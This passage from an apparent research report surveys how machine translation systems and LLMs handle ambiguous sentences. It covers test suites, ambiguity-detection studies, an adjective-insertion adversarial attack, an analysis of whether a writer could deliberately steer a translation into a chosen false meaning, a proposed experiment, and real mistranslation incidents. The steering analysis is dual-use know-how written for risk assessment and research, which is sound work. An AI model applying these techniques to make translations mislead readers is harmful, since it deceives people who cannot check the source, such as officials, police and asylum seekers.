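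The same language pair can preserve one ambiguity and not another. These Chinese phrases come from Mo and colleagues:

| Chinese phrase | First reading | Second reading | Natural English with both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 小型宠物商店 | a pet shop that is small | a shop for small pets | small pet shop |
| 进口飞机引擎 | an aircraft engine from abroad | the engine of an aircraft from abroad | imported aircraft engine |
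| 保护主人的猫 | the cat that protects its owner | protect the owner's cat | none |
| 关于老师的意见 | opinions about the teacher | about the teacher's opinions | none |
| 牛奶面包 | bread made with milk | milk and bread | none |

### Test suites from 2020 to 2025

Ambiguous sentences are too rare in ordinary test sets to affect a system's average score much. Linguists therefore write *test suites*, sets of sentences that each check one difficulty. WMT has invited researchers to contribute such suites every year since 2019, because serious flaws can otherwise become "hidden in the average".

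The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) maintains one of the largest test suites. In *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020) used it to test 11 German–English systems on 107 grammatical and lexical phenomena. Each sentence comes with rules that recognise right and wrong translations. For example, "Das Gericht gestern Abend war lecker" means that last night's dish was delicious. "Gericht" can also mean "court", so a translation that calls the court delicious is marked wrong. A human annotator judged the roughly 10% of outputs that the rules didn't cover.

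Only 18 of the suite's 5,514 valid items were structurally ambiguous sentences. On average, the systems translated 60.6% of these 18 correctly, compared with 72.0% of the 63 lexically ambiguous sentences. Two systems were much weaker than the rest, but structural ambiguity was still harder for the others, which averaged 69.1% and 78.5%.

Four anonymised commercial services got between 12 and 15 of the 18 sentences right (66.7 to 83.3%). This looks like a large difference, but it comes from three sentences. With a pooled accuracy of 0.75, the test that Avramidis and colleagues use to compare systems gives

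$$z = \frac{0.833 - 0.667}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{18}\right)}} \approx 1.15$$

and the difference would only be significant above 1.64. The scores can't tell a buyer which of the four services handles structural ambiguity best.

The weakest system got only 2 of the 18 right. It had trained on 56% of the human-translated data that the best system used, and on no artificial data. It did badly in most categories, though not in negation, and ambiguity was among the worst affected. Systems may therefore need a lot of text to learn which readings are plausible.

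The 2025 English-to-Russian edition no longer has a separate category for structural ambiguity. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya et al., 2025) compares ten of the best WMT25 systems on 465 items. Its ambiguity category has ten items, all lexical, on which the systems averaged 97.0% and eight made no mistakes. The rise from 72.0% doesn't measure progress, because the sentences and the language pair are both different. Compounds were still difficult, with an average of 60% on six items, though a system can group a compound's words correctly and still mistranslate it.

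The 2025 edition is also a poor guide to deliberate ambiguity. If an item has several readings, the annotators accept the most expected one and disregard unusual contexts. They also removed some items that were hard to judge without context. Both decisions make the comparison between systems fairer. But a system that always picks the expected reading would do well in this test, and someone who wants to mislead a translator may choose a sentence for which that reading is wrong.

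One of the remaining items, "He ran under the porch", may mean that he ran to a place under the porch or that he was already running around there. Russian can force a translator to choose, because the ending of the word for "porch" depends on which is meant. The annotators accepted any plausible reading, but Manakhimova and colleagues describe a literal translation with the first meaning as questionable.

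Many systems now avoid choosing a gender when the source sentence doesn't specify one. Russian past-tense verbs show the gender of the subject, whereas "I bought" doesn't. In 2025, for the first time, the systems consistently wrote both forms, using "купил(а)", where the bracketed letter makes the verb feminine. Manakhimova and colleagues saw this in 33 of the 42 systems that translated the suite. An extra letter can cover both genders, but covering both readings of an ambiguous sentence usually requires two translations, which translation software rarely offers.

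### Russian sentences with two datives

The best evidence on how commercial services handle one structural ambiguity comes from Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher's *Testing the Syntactic Competence of Large Language Models with a Translation Task*, which used Russian sentences such as "nam im dat' bylo nechego" (word for word, "to us to them to give was nothing"). Both pronouns are in the dative case, which can mark either the person who would receive something or the person who has nothing to give. The sentence can therefore mean "we had nothing to give them" or "they had nothing to give us". In the original text, somebody has just asked for plain water, so the first reading is right.

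Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher took 74 passages from Russian web pages, keeping only those in which the context left both human annotators in no doubt. In June 2024, seven tools translated them into English. The study scored only whether the pronouns had the right roles:

| Tool | Accuracy | Wrong passages out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Omni | 95% | 4 |
| ChatGPT Turbo | 89% | 8 |
| Google Gemini | 89% | 8 |
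| Perplexity | 89% | 8 |
| DeepL | 85% | 11 |
| Google Translate | 74% | 19 |
| Yandex | 66% | 25 |

Each mistake reverses who would give something to whom, although the surrounding text makes the roles clear.

The mistakes follow a pattern. An earlier study by Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher had found two tendencies in how Russians write such sentences. The pronouns tend to appear in the same order as the verbs they belong to, and "I", "we" or "you" tends to have the more active role. Both tendencies are cues that a translator could use, and sometimes they point to the wrong reading. The number of passages in each row follows from the published counts, since every passage went through seven tools:

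| Word order points to | Person points to | Passages | Accuracy across all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right reading | the right reading | 17 | 98% |
| the right reading | the wrong reading | 13 | 85% |
| the wrong reading | the right reading | 37 | 83% |
| the wrong reading | the wrong reading | 7 | 51% |

When both cues are misleading, the tools do no better than chance. This result comes from only seven passages, so the true rate could be quite different. However, a regression that allows for differences between passages and tools confirms that both cues matter.

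In one of the hardest passages, the speaker is in trouble but isn't calling for help, because the people above are too far away and "have nothing to throw to me". The speaker then asks how it would be possible to hold on to a rope even if they threw one. This context makes the pronouns clear to a human reader, but six of the seven tools got them wrong, so the tools do not always use context.

The chatbots made mistakes only on passages that at least one of the three dedicated translators also got wrong. Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher suggests that the chatbots use context better, but doesn't test this. The companies have since replaced most of these models, and the study didn't compare the tools with human translators. The percentages are therefore less informative than the pattern that tools go wrong most often where ordinary usage suggests the wrong reading.

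### Can language models tell that a sentence is ambiguous?

A translation system that detected an ambiguity could prompt the user to clarify or translate both readings. Mo and colleagues tested whether LLMs detect ambiguity. Their dataset, CHA-Gen, contains 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous.

The researchers began with 18 sentence structures that the Chinese linguist Feng had identified as potentially ambiguous. They wrote a few examples of each, then used LLMs to generate many more. A program checked whether the new sentences had the intended structure, and DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that reasons before it answers, judged whether they were ambiguous. Two people reviewed the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had called ambiguous. The researchers don't mention reviewing the rest, so some of the "unambiguous" sentences may have a second reading that the model missed.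 The number of ambiguous examples per structure ranges from 25 to 356.

The researchers asked 12 open models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 families whether each sentence was ambiguous. The models had to answer with a single word, and their accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57.7%, the share of sentences that were unambiguous. Only two models did better, and one of them, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, scored 58.3% largely by answering "no". The 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 answered "yes" to almost every sentence.

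In a second task, the models were given an ambiguous sentence and a similar unambiguous one and had to pick the more ambiguous. Each pair appeared in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 51 to 56%. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better at either task.

Results were just as uneven on CHAmbi, an older collection of longer Chinese sentences, mostly from the internet. Accuracy in the pair task ranged from 26 to 62%, so some models did worse than guessing.

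Telling the models to reason step by step helped in most cases, making their answers more balanced and improving their results on the pairs. On single sentences, most models scored higher on macro-F1, which weights both answers equally, but lost some accuracy. The models were therefore better at the task than the one-word test had indicated, but they still found it hard.

The written reasoning of Qwen3-32B shows three kinds of mistake. One is missing the second reading. The phrase 照顾花园的园丁 can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", but the model identified only the first and concluded that no other interpretation existed.

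In other cases it gives the wrong reason for an ambiguity. It called a sentence about "scientific evidence" ambiguous because people might understand evidence differently, which is vagueness rather than a second grammatical reading. It can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the accuracy figures include some answers that were correct by luck.

The most revealing mistake is to find both readings and then discard one. 全部损坏的机器设备 can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model described both readings, but rated the first as more usual and classified the phrase as unambiguous. A translation service that relied on this model to flag ambiguous sentences would fail to warn users when the less usual reading was intended.

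### Measuring uncertainty by translating repeatedly

A model might fail to describe an ambiguity, yet its translations might still vary between the two readings. To measure this, Mo and colleagues had 11 Qwen models translate each sentence into English 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A smaller model, trained on judgements by GPT-4.1, then identified which translations meant the same thing, and the researchers grouped them by meaning.

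If $p_i$ is the share of translations in group $i$, the *semantic entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If all 50 translations mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. With natural logarithms, it is 0.50 if 40 translations have one meaning and 10 have another, and 0.69 if the split is 25 to 25. It can be higher if the translations have more than two meanings.

Every model had a higher average entropy for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 1.32 and 1.07 before instruction tuning (the *base model*) and 0.41 and 0.31 after it. So ambiguity does affect how the models translate, although they are bad at reporting it.

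No single entropy value separates ambiguous sentences from clear ones for both models, because the base model varied more on clear sentences than the tuned model did on ambiguous ones. Some of that variation is probably bad translation, since base models are harder to control and their average CometKiwi scores were lower.

Individual sentences show the effect of tuning more clearly. The table gives the share of 50 translations with each reading. It leaves out other meanings and poor translations, so the shares don't always add up to 100%.

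| Source | Reading | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, tuned | Qwen3-14B, base | Qwen3-14B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 保护主人的猫 | the cat that protects its owner | 36% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| 保护主人的猫 | protect the owner's cat | 46% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| 帮助的是那个老人 | the old man gets help | 34% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 帮助的是那个老人 | the old man is the one who helped | 46% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 帮助的是弱者 | the weak get help | 56% | 78% | 62% | 92% |
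| 帮助的是弱者 | the weak are the ones who help | 14% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

For the sentence about the cat, the two tuned models always give opposite translations. A user who asks either model 50 times gets the same meaning every time and might take that as confirmation that the translation is right. They would have to ask a second model to find the disagreement.

Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, citing a smaller gap in entropy between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences after tuning. This is weak evidence, because tuning reduces entropy for all sentences. In relative terms, the gap is larger after tuning in four of the five models they tested both before and after. For Qwen3-8B, ambiguous sentences had 23% more entropy than unambiguous ones before tuning and 33% more afterwards.

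A better argument is that tuned models less often have higher entropy for the ambiguous sentence of a pair than for the other. That comparison doesn't depend on the overall level of entropy, though pairs in which both sentences have an entropy of 0 may explain part of the result. The cat example is harder to explain away, because a model that had produced both valid readings stopped producing one of them.

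The last two sentences in the table have the same structure, but replacing "that old man" with "the weak" changes which reading the tuned models prefer, presumably because texts more often describe the weak as receiving help than giving it. A writer who knew such preferences might try to use them to steer a translation.

Low entropy doesn't always mean that a model has overlooked an ambiguity. If all 50 translations of 小型宠物商店 are "small pet shop", the entropy is 0, but the English keeps both readings. Mo and colleagues noticed a similar effect in CHAmbi with unclear pronouns, which can often stay unclear in English. An entropy score is therefore most informative when the target language forces a choice between readings.

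None of the models in these tests has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind leading commercial services. The test sentences are also short, averaging 7.4 characters, and have no context, so a human translator would have to guess as well. The experiments show that models commit to one reading without signalling doubt, but they don't measure how often models would choose the wrong reading in a real document.

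### Few items and no adversary

Test suites are good at showing which constructions cause trouble, including errors that an average score would miss, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a system fails. If ten sentences were a random sample and a system translated them all correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 28% (by the usual 95% interval). Linguists pick the sentences by hand, which adds further uncertainty.

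The tests also use sentences chosen to represent a construction, so the scores measure average performance, not the worst case. ChatGPT Omni made four mistakes in 74 Russian passages, which is a good result for an ordinary user, but a manipulator might need only one such mistake.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a search for the worst case. Its 260 contributors wrote 3,456 inputs, in 109 languages, that current systems translate badly. The benchmark accepts an input only if at least eight of ten automatic translations fail and a human translation passes. For each input, the contributor writes a rule that names the error, so an LLM can check for that error even if it would have made the same mistake.

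Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". "Nurses" leaves the gender open, but holding a men's record implies that they are men. The example shows that recent large models can also follow the most common association when the sentence rules it out, although the ambiguity here isn't syntactic.

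Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't estimate the translation quality a typical user gets, since it consists of failures. It also doesn't measure how well someone could manipulate a translation, because contributors could submit any error they found and nobody asked them to produce a particular false translation.

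## Whether ambiguity can be used to steer a translation

Someone who wants to steer a translation with an ambiguous sentence needs four things to be true at once:

- People who read the source text take it one way.
- The translation system reliably takes it the other way.
- The target language has no natural sentence with both meanings, so the translation must commit to one.
- The person who reads the translation can't check it against the source.

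If readers of the source text disagree about what an ambiguous sentence means, some of them will see the meaning the writer wanted to hide from them. The writer also cannot be sure which meaning the translation will have if the system is unpredictable. A translation that keeps both meanings does not by itself mislead anyone, and a reader who can check the source will find the second meaning.

In return, the writer gets a text with no errors. An investigator can point to a misspelling, even if the writer calls it a typo. With ambiguous syntax, a bilingual investigator will find a grammatical sentence and a translation that matches one of its readings. The writer can truthfully say that the software misunderstood.

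The probabilities of meeting the first two conditions multiply. If a share $h$ of source readers take the first meaning and a share $m$ of translations give the second, a randomly chosen reader and a randomly chosen translation differ in the intended way with probability $h \times m$. With $h = 0.9$ and $m = 0.2$, that is 18%. But writers choose their sentences, so success depends on whether they can find one for which both shares are high.

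### Sentences that mislead people too

Garden-path sentences look like good candidates for steering a translation. They have one correct parse, but their opening words suggest another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first read "the deer" as the object of "hunted", then find that it has to be the subject of "ran". A comma after "hunted" would prevent this, and leaving it out hardly looks suspicious.

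But people often don't recover. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed native English speakers such sentences one word at a time and then asked questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" Only 37% of the answers were right, and that average includes easier versions with the clauses reversed, so the score on the garden paths themselves was lower. Some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable guesses, because the sentence doesn't rule out that the man was hunting the deer. But people also did badly with verbs like "washed", where the grammar settles the question.

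The best LLM in the study, o1-preview, averaged 78%. A garden-path sentence may therefore mislead readers of the source text while the system parses it correctly, which is the opposite of what this attack needs. Larger models also tended to have difficulty with the same sentences as people, which leaves less difference between the two for a manipulator to exploit.

In *Adversarial Testing of Statistical Parsers*, Fong tested parsers, programs that label the grammatical structure of a sentence, on 78 garden-path sentences. In October 2018, Google's commercial parser correctly parsed 62% of those in which the noun after the first verb was a plausible object of that verb, and 73% of those in which the first verb takes no object. It parsed "When the captain was sailing the truck crossed over the bridge" as if the captain were sailing the truck.

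Another parser, UDPipe, scored 69 to 81%. An older one from Berkeley got all 78 right but did no better than Google's on sentences like "That the Giants lost the World Series really sucks". On the sentences whose first verb takes no object, Google's parser and UDPipe had no errors in common. A writer would have trouble using one system's failures to predict another's, and a parser's mistakes don't show what a machine translator would output.

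*Learning Parse and Translation Decisions From Examples With Rich Context*, a 1997 thesis on a translation system, treats garden-path sentences as a minor nuisance because they are rare in practice. Their rarity is reassuring only when they occur by accident, since someone can deliberately write as many as they like.

### Which noun a relative clause describes

A sentence with two complete readings is better for steering a translation, provided that people and systems tend to choose different readings. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, using MultiWho, a set of 1,728 sentences in six languages. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man could have the beard. The researchers put the question "who had a beard?" to 65 native English speakers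 and to three LLMs in all six languages.

In English, people chose the farther noun (the son) 27% of the time and the models chose it 15 to 20% of the time. Both usually chose the nearer noun, so an English writer who relied on that default would mostly get the translation that readers of the source expect.

The other languages look more promising for an attacker. The table shows how often each model chose the farther noun, averaged over three orderings of the answer choices. The human preferences come from earlier studies.

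| Language | Readers tend to choose | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | nearer noun | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Chinese | nearer noun | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| Japanese | farther noun | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Korean | farther noun | 14% | 28% | 41% |
| Russian | farther noun | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Spanish | farther noun | 25% | 40% | 56% |

In Korean, readers tend to choose one interpretation and all three models tend to choose the other. These preferences are far from unanimous, though, and nobody tested these particular Korean sentences on people. The order of the answer choices also affected the results. Llama chose the farther noun in Korean 23% of the time with one order and 55% with the order reversed.

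*Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025), by the same team, gives more reason for doubt. With a different set of sentences, GPT-4o chose the farther noun in 22% of its Spanish answers and 27% of its German ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in 88% and 93%. To steer a translation, a writer would have to know which system the reader uses. The paper also describes Spanish readers as preferring the nearer noun, so it isn't settled which noun human readers prefer either.

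Plausibility has a stronger effect than habit. When the sentence mentioned "the son of the woman who had a beard", GPT-4o took the son to be the bearded one 74% of the time, up from 20%. People also shifted toward the son, but only to 64%. This ten-point gap could matter when the unlikely reading is true, as in a text about a woman who does have a beard. But the gap is small, and both studies asked comprehension questions. A model may answer a question one way and translate the sentence another.

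### Steering with one adjective

The clearest evidence that a writer can steer a translator by changing the context concerns lexical ambiguity, not syntax. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, begin with an example from Google Translate, which correctly translated "John met his wife in the spring of 1988" into German. When they changed the phrase to "the hot spring of 1988", it mistranslated "spring" as a source of hot water instead of the season.

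They suspected that models rely on which words occurred together in training. To measure this, they counted how often each context word $w_i$ appeared in the training data alongside the ambiguous word in each sense $c$, and averaged over the sentence $S$:

$$B(S, c) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_i \text{count}(w_i, c)$$

A high value of $B(S, c_{\text{wrong}}) - B(S, c_{\text{right}})$ is the warning sign. Suppose the words of a ten-word sentence have total counts of 400 with "spring" as a season and 250 with "spring" as a water source. The difference is 25 − 40 = −15, which favours the season. Adding "hot", with counts of 10 and 300, raises the totals to 410 and 550 over eleven words. The difference becomes about +13, so the model will probably choose the water source.

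The measure predicted errors well. In about 85% of random pairings of a mistranslated sentence with a correctly translated one, the mistranslated sentence had the higher difference.

Emelin and colleagues then turned it into an attack on English–German NMT models. A program inserted or replaced one adjective describing an ambiguous noun, using only adjectives that the training data had paired with that noun in its correct sense. It discarded sentences that a language model scored as much less natural than the original. An attack counted only if the NMT model had translated the noun correctly before the change and then switched to the particular wrong sense that the adjective suggested. For instance, adding "large" to a sentence about a driver opening the boot of a car made the model translate "boot" as footwear.

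From millions of candidates, the researchers picked the 10,000 that looked most promising for film subtitles and the 10,000 that looked most promising for news. Between 4.6% and 24.4% of these worked, depending on the model and the text. That was up to 4.25 times the rate for candidates picked at random.

They also checked whether people still understood the word. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense in 11.2% of the altered sentences and 11.5% of ordinary ones, so the adjective did not confuse them. The judges rated the altered sentences slightly less natural (3.9 against 4.2 out of 5), though their agreement on these ratings was poor.

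Attacks transferred poorly between models. The overlap, meaning the number of attacks that worked on both models divided by the number that worked on at least one, was 5.7 to 18.2% between different model designs. Even two Transformers that differed only in their random starting point overlapped by just 12.4% on news and 25.2% on subtitles. If both models are equally vulnerable, an overlap of 25.2% means that about 40% of the attacks that work on one also work on the other, and 5.7% means about 11%. A writer would therefore do better to test sentences on the actual translation service than on a different model.

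### Rare meanings of common words

A writer may be able to steer a translation without any statistics. In *DIBIMT*, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) tested 22 systems on 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous word whose meaning is clear from context, such as "shot" in "He poured a shot of whiskey". Annotators listed right and wrong translations of each word in eight languages.

Google Translate got 57% right, DeepL 66% and GPT-4 71%. These figures leave out translations that matched neither list (15 to 16% for the two services and 25% for GPT-4). The sentences were deliberately difficult, and GPT-4 translated them in November 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system fails on ordinary text.

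Which errors a system makes is more useful to a manipulator than how many it makes. On average, 76% of the wrong translations gave the word a more common meaning than the right one, and 51% gave the word's most common meaning. Accuracy was about 35 points lower for words used in their ninth most common sense or a rarer one than for words used in their most common sense. So a writer who uses a common word in a rare but clear sense can make a fair guess at how it will be mistranslated, if it is.

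Lexical ambiguity thus nearly meets the first three conditions at once. Readers agree on the meaning, the errors tend to go in a known direction, and the target language often has separate words for the two senses. However, many of the resulting translations would look odd, as when a car's large boot is translated as footwear, and readers are more likely to check a translation that looks odd.

### Languages that force a choice

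Small details determine whether a translation has to resolve a structural ambiguity. A German translation of "the daughter of the lawyer who lives in Rome" has to specify which of them lives in Rome if the lawyer is a man, because the German word for "who" takes the gender of the noun it refers to. If "daughter" is replaced with "son", the German can keep both readings.

MultiWho's sentences are designed to avoid this kind of agreement, and the construction is ambiguous in all six languages. A translator can often preserve the ambiguity, which weakens the case for using such sentences to steer a translation. However, if English readers tend to choose the nearer noun and Japanese readers the farther one, a translation that preserves the ambiguity could still leave the two audiences with different beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested this.

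*The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) reports Dutch translations that followed the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence. Its test sentences joined two statements with "and", as in "The farmers think that the butchers laugh, and an error can only be seen…". The second statement is meant to stand alone, but it could also be something the farmers think. Dutch word order differs between the two readings, so a translation has to follow one of them, and sometimes it was the unlikely one. This shows that the error occurs but is little evidence of how often, because the experimenters joined the statements artificially and hadn't set out to study ambiguity.

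When a system is forced to choose between meanings, its choice can also be very predictable. *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that systems often fall back on gender stereotypes when they translate a genderless pronoun into "he" or "she". This ambiguity isn't structural, but a writer could foresee the result without testing.

Systems can also choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence when a benchmark's instructions are not to. Zouhar and colleagues included a Latin line, traditionally an oracle's answer to a soldier, that can mean either "you will return, never will you die in war" or "you will return never, you will die in war". Most models' German translations gave only the reading in which the soldier survives. Mo and colleagues likewise found that a bias towards the dominant reading of short Chinese phrases persisted across models.

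### What the reader of the translation can check

*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that someone who reads only the translation may see no sign that the source was ambiguous.

A reader who has the source text could ask an LLM whether it is ambiguous. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when small changes make a sentence ambiguous or clear. They started with eight English sentences, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", and produced 1,097 by replacing single words and swapping word order. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while "book" leaves only one that makes sense.

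Four LLMs with about 7 billion parameters correctly judged whether a sentence was ambiguous 36 to 53% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. Gemma scored highest, but it called almost every sentence ambiguous. Most of the models did worst on sentences in which a replacement had removed the ambiguity, perhaps because they recognised the famous original. A reader who relied on these models to detect ambiguity would get many false alarms.

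The models' internal states were more informative. A simple classifier trained on the vectors for the last noun or the final full stop separated ambiguous from clear sentences with at least 90% accuracy. But it was trained on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, so it may have learned which nouns are optical instruments instead. Even if the classifier does detect ambiguity, only the company running a commercial service could use it to warn customers, who can't see the model's internal states.

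### The experiment that is missing

No one in the research literature seems to have used structural ambiguity to get a chosen false translation from a commercial service. The attacks by Wallace and colleagues replaced or added tokens, and the MITRE paraphrase attacks were made without regard to which reading a translation gave.

Ambiguity can cause mistranslations by accident. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes a film review that mentions "a similarly affecting scene", meaning one that is just as moving. Google Translate's Chinese version had "a similar influence scene", apparently because the system attached "similarly" to the wrong word.

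The closest evidence is still Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher's work on Russian sentences with two datives, in which the translation tools' mistakes followed a pattern. That work does not show a writer using such a pattern to predict and cause a failure.

An experiment could test whether writers can use ambiguity to steer a translation. Writers would get short messages with a fixed meaning and write two versions of each, one that they expect a named service to translate correctly and one whose meaning they expect it to reverse. They would record their predictions before seeing any translation. The experimenters would discard a pair unless at least 90% of native readers took the intended meaning from both versions.

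The researchers would then place each version in a full paragraph and run it through several live services on different days. An attack would succeed if the service translated the first version with its intended meaning and the second with the predicted false one. Native readers of the target language would see only the translation and report what they think happened and whether anything looked wrong.

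The test most needs a comparison group, because services sometimes choose the wrong reading anyway. Other people should reword the same messages without trying to mislead the software. If the service mistranslates 5% of these ordinary rewordings and 20% of the writers' versions, about 75 messages in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a second round, the writers should try about 20 wordings on the service before choosing one, because a real manipulator could do that too. If the writers beat the comparison group only in that round, they can find the software's mistakes but can't predict them, and would have to search again whenever the company updates its model.

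## Use in government, education and business, and recorded failures

A false translation does harm when somebody acts on it, usually somebody who can't read the source text. In the United States, many such readers work in public offices, where officials use software both to write to residents with limited English and to read what they write. There were nearly 28 million such residents in 2023, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *New Frameworks for Language Access*.

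*AI in Government Language Access Programs* (2026), by BIG Language Solutions, counts more than 30 systems for translation and interpretation, at ten or more agencies, in the federal government's 2025 inventory of its AI systems. The company, which sells language services, adds that public bodies at every level use machine translation for web pages, routine letters and live captions at meetings. The count does not measure how many texts the systems translate or how often anyone checks the results.

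### The "good morning" arrest

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer at a building site in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His caption was an Arabic greeting. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to confirm the translation. Police arrested the man without asking an Arabic-speaking officer to read the post, and released him after a few hours of questioning.

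Reports differ on how much the police confirmed. Haaretz wrote that they confirmed the details, including the mistranslation. According to a wire report published by Arab News as *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), they confirmed only that the man was mistakenly arrested on suspicion of incitement and would not comment on the rest. Facebook admitted the error, and one of its engineering managers apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo for *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

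The usual explanation is a confusion of one letter. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, writes that the colloquial greeting and the phrase for "hurt them" differ by a single letter, and Ebrahimi and colleagues also treat this as the cause. Facebook's statement doesn't give one. Readers of a linguistics blog who knew Arabic looked at the screenshot and suggested three possibilities in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017):

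| What the software may have done | Arabic word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (the word in the post) | يصبحهم | may He give them a good morning |
| Mistaken ص for ذ | يذبحهم | he will slaughter them |
| Overlooked the ح | يصبهم | it hurts them |
| Read the right word in a rare sense | يصبحهم | he attacks them in the morning |

The missing ح fits "hurt them" best. If the software had interpreted the word as "slaughter", it would probably have produced a stronger translation. The rare sense would explain "attack", but the commenter who found it in a dictionary had never heard of it. Another commenter noted that the Hebrew verb in the screenshot can mean "hurt" as well as "strike", so the Hebrew and English translations may have meant the same thing.

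Under all of these explanations, the man had spelt his greeting correctly. The word is colloquial, and one commenter suspected that it was rare in the formal Arabic used to train the software. The software was probably an NMT model, since Facebook had announced its move to neural translation two months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017). A rare word affects a model much as a typo does, and the model may translate it as a similar word from its training data. This could help a manipulator, since a dialect word that every local reader understands doesn't look like tampering.

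Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that "fish bicycle" would have been a much less harmful mistranslation of "good morning". No officer would have acted on it. The actual mistranslation, "attack them", was fluent and fitted the photo, and the police were looking for that kind of threat.

### Consent to a search in Kansas

A few weeks before that arrest, at about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a driver who spoke very little English. The trooper spoke no Spanish, so he typed his questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. The trooper asked to search the car, took the answer as a yes, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

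Without a warrant, the search was legal only if Cruz-Zamora had consented to it. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that the government hadn't proved consent and excluded the drugs as evidence.

The error came from a lexical ambiguity in the word "search" that no English speaker would have noticed. The trooper testified that he had typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?", and Google Translate turned the first of these into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". "Buscar" normally means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car". In English, "search" can mean to look through a car or, with "for", to look for one. Spanish has other verbs for the first meaning, such as "registrar", and the software used the wrong verb.

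The transcript suggests that the question confused the driver. Shortly before his supposed consent, he said in Spanish, "it is in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", followed by "How?" or "What?". He seems to have been reading out or answering something about looking for an object. The trooper typed again, and the driver replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody knows what he was agreeing to, because nobody saved the trooper's questions or Google's translations. An interpreter counted nine times during the stop when the driver said he didn't understand.

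The government also argued that the trooper had relied on the software in good faith. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, particularly when he had more reliable options. A Texas court had decided the other way in 2017 in Salas Antuna, where an officer had used the same mistranslation in almost the same words, "Puedo buscar?". In that case there was other evidence that the driver had understood, because the officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and to the boot of the car, and the driver had opened it.

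### Refugees and asylum seekers

US immigration officers have used the same free services to read what refugees post online. A legal aid group obtained an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) and shared it with ProPublica, which reported on it in *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators*. The manual recommends online translation services as "the most efficient approach" and gives step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The part the agency released covers only people joining a spouse or parent who already has refugee status, and 1,679 refugees entered that way in 2017.

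The agency had reason to know better, since a draft review of one of its own pilot programmes had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient" for social media. According to the manual, translation services may fail on dialect and slang. Each officer must still decide when to ask for an expert, though an officer who can't read the language has little basis for deciding.

In 2019, ProPublica asked language professors to run casual tweets through machine translation services. An Urdu sentence about being spanked a lot and loved a lot by one's parents came out as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." A satirical Persian question about whose child lives in America became "When will you taste America?" The tweets were hand-picked, and no refugee is known to have suffered from these mistranslations. An academic also told ProPublica that services might struggle with "low-key",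 one of the phrases that Zogaj and colleagues' LLM later overused.

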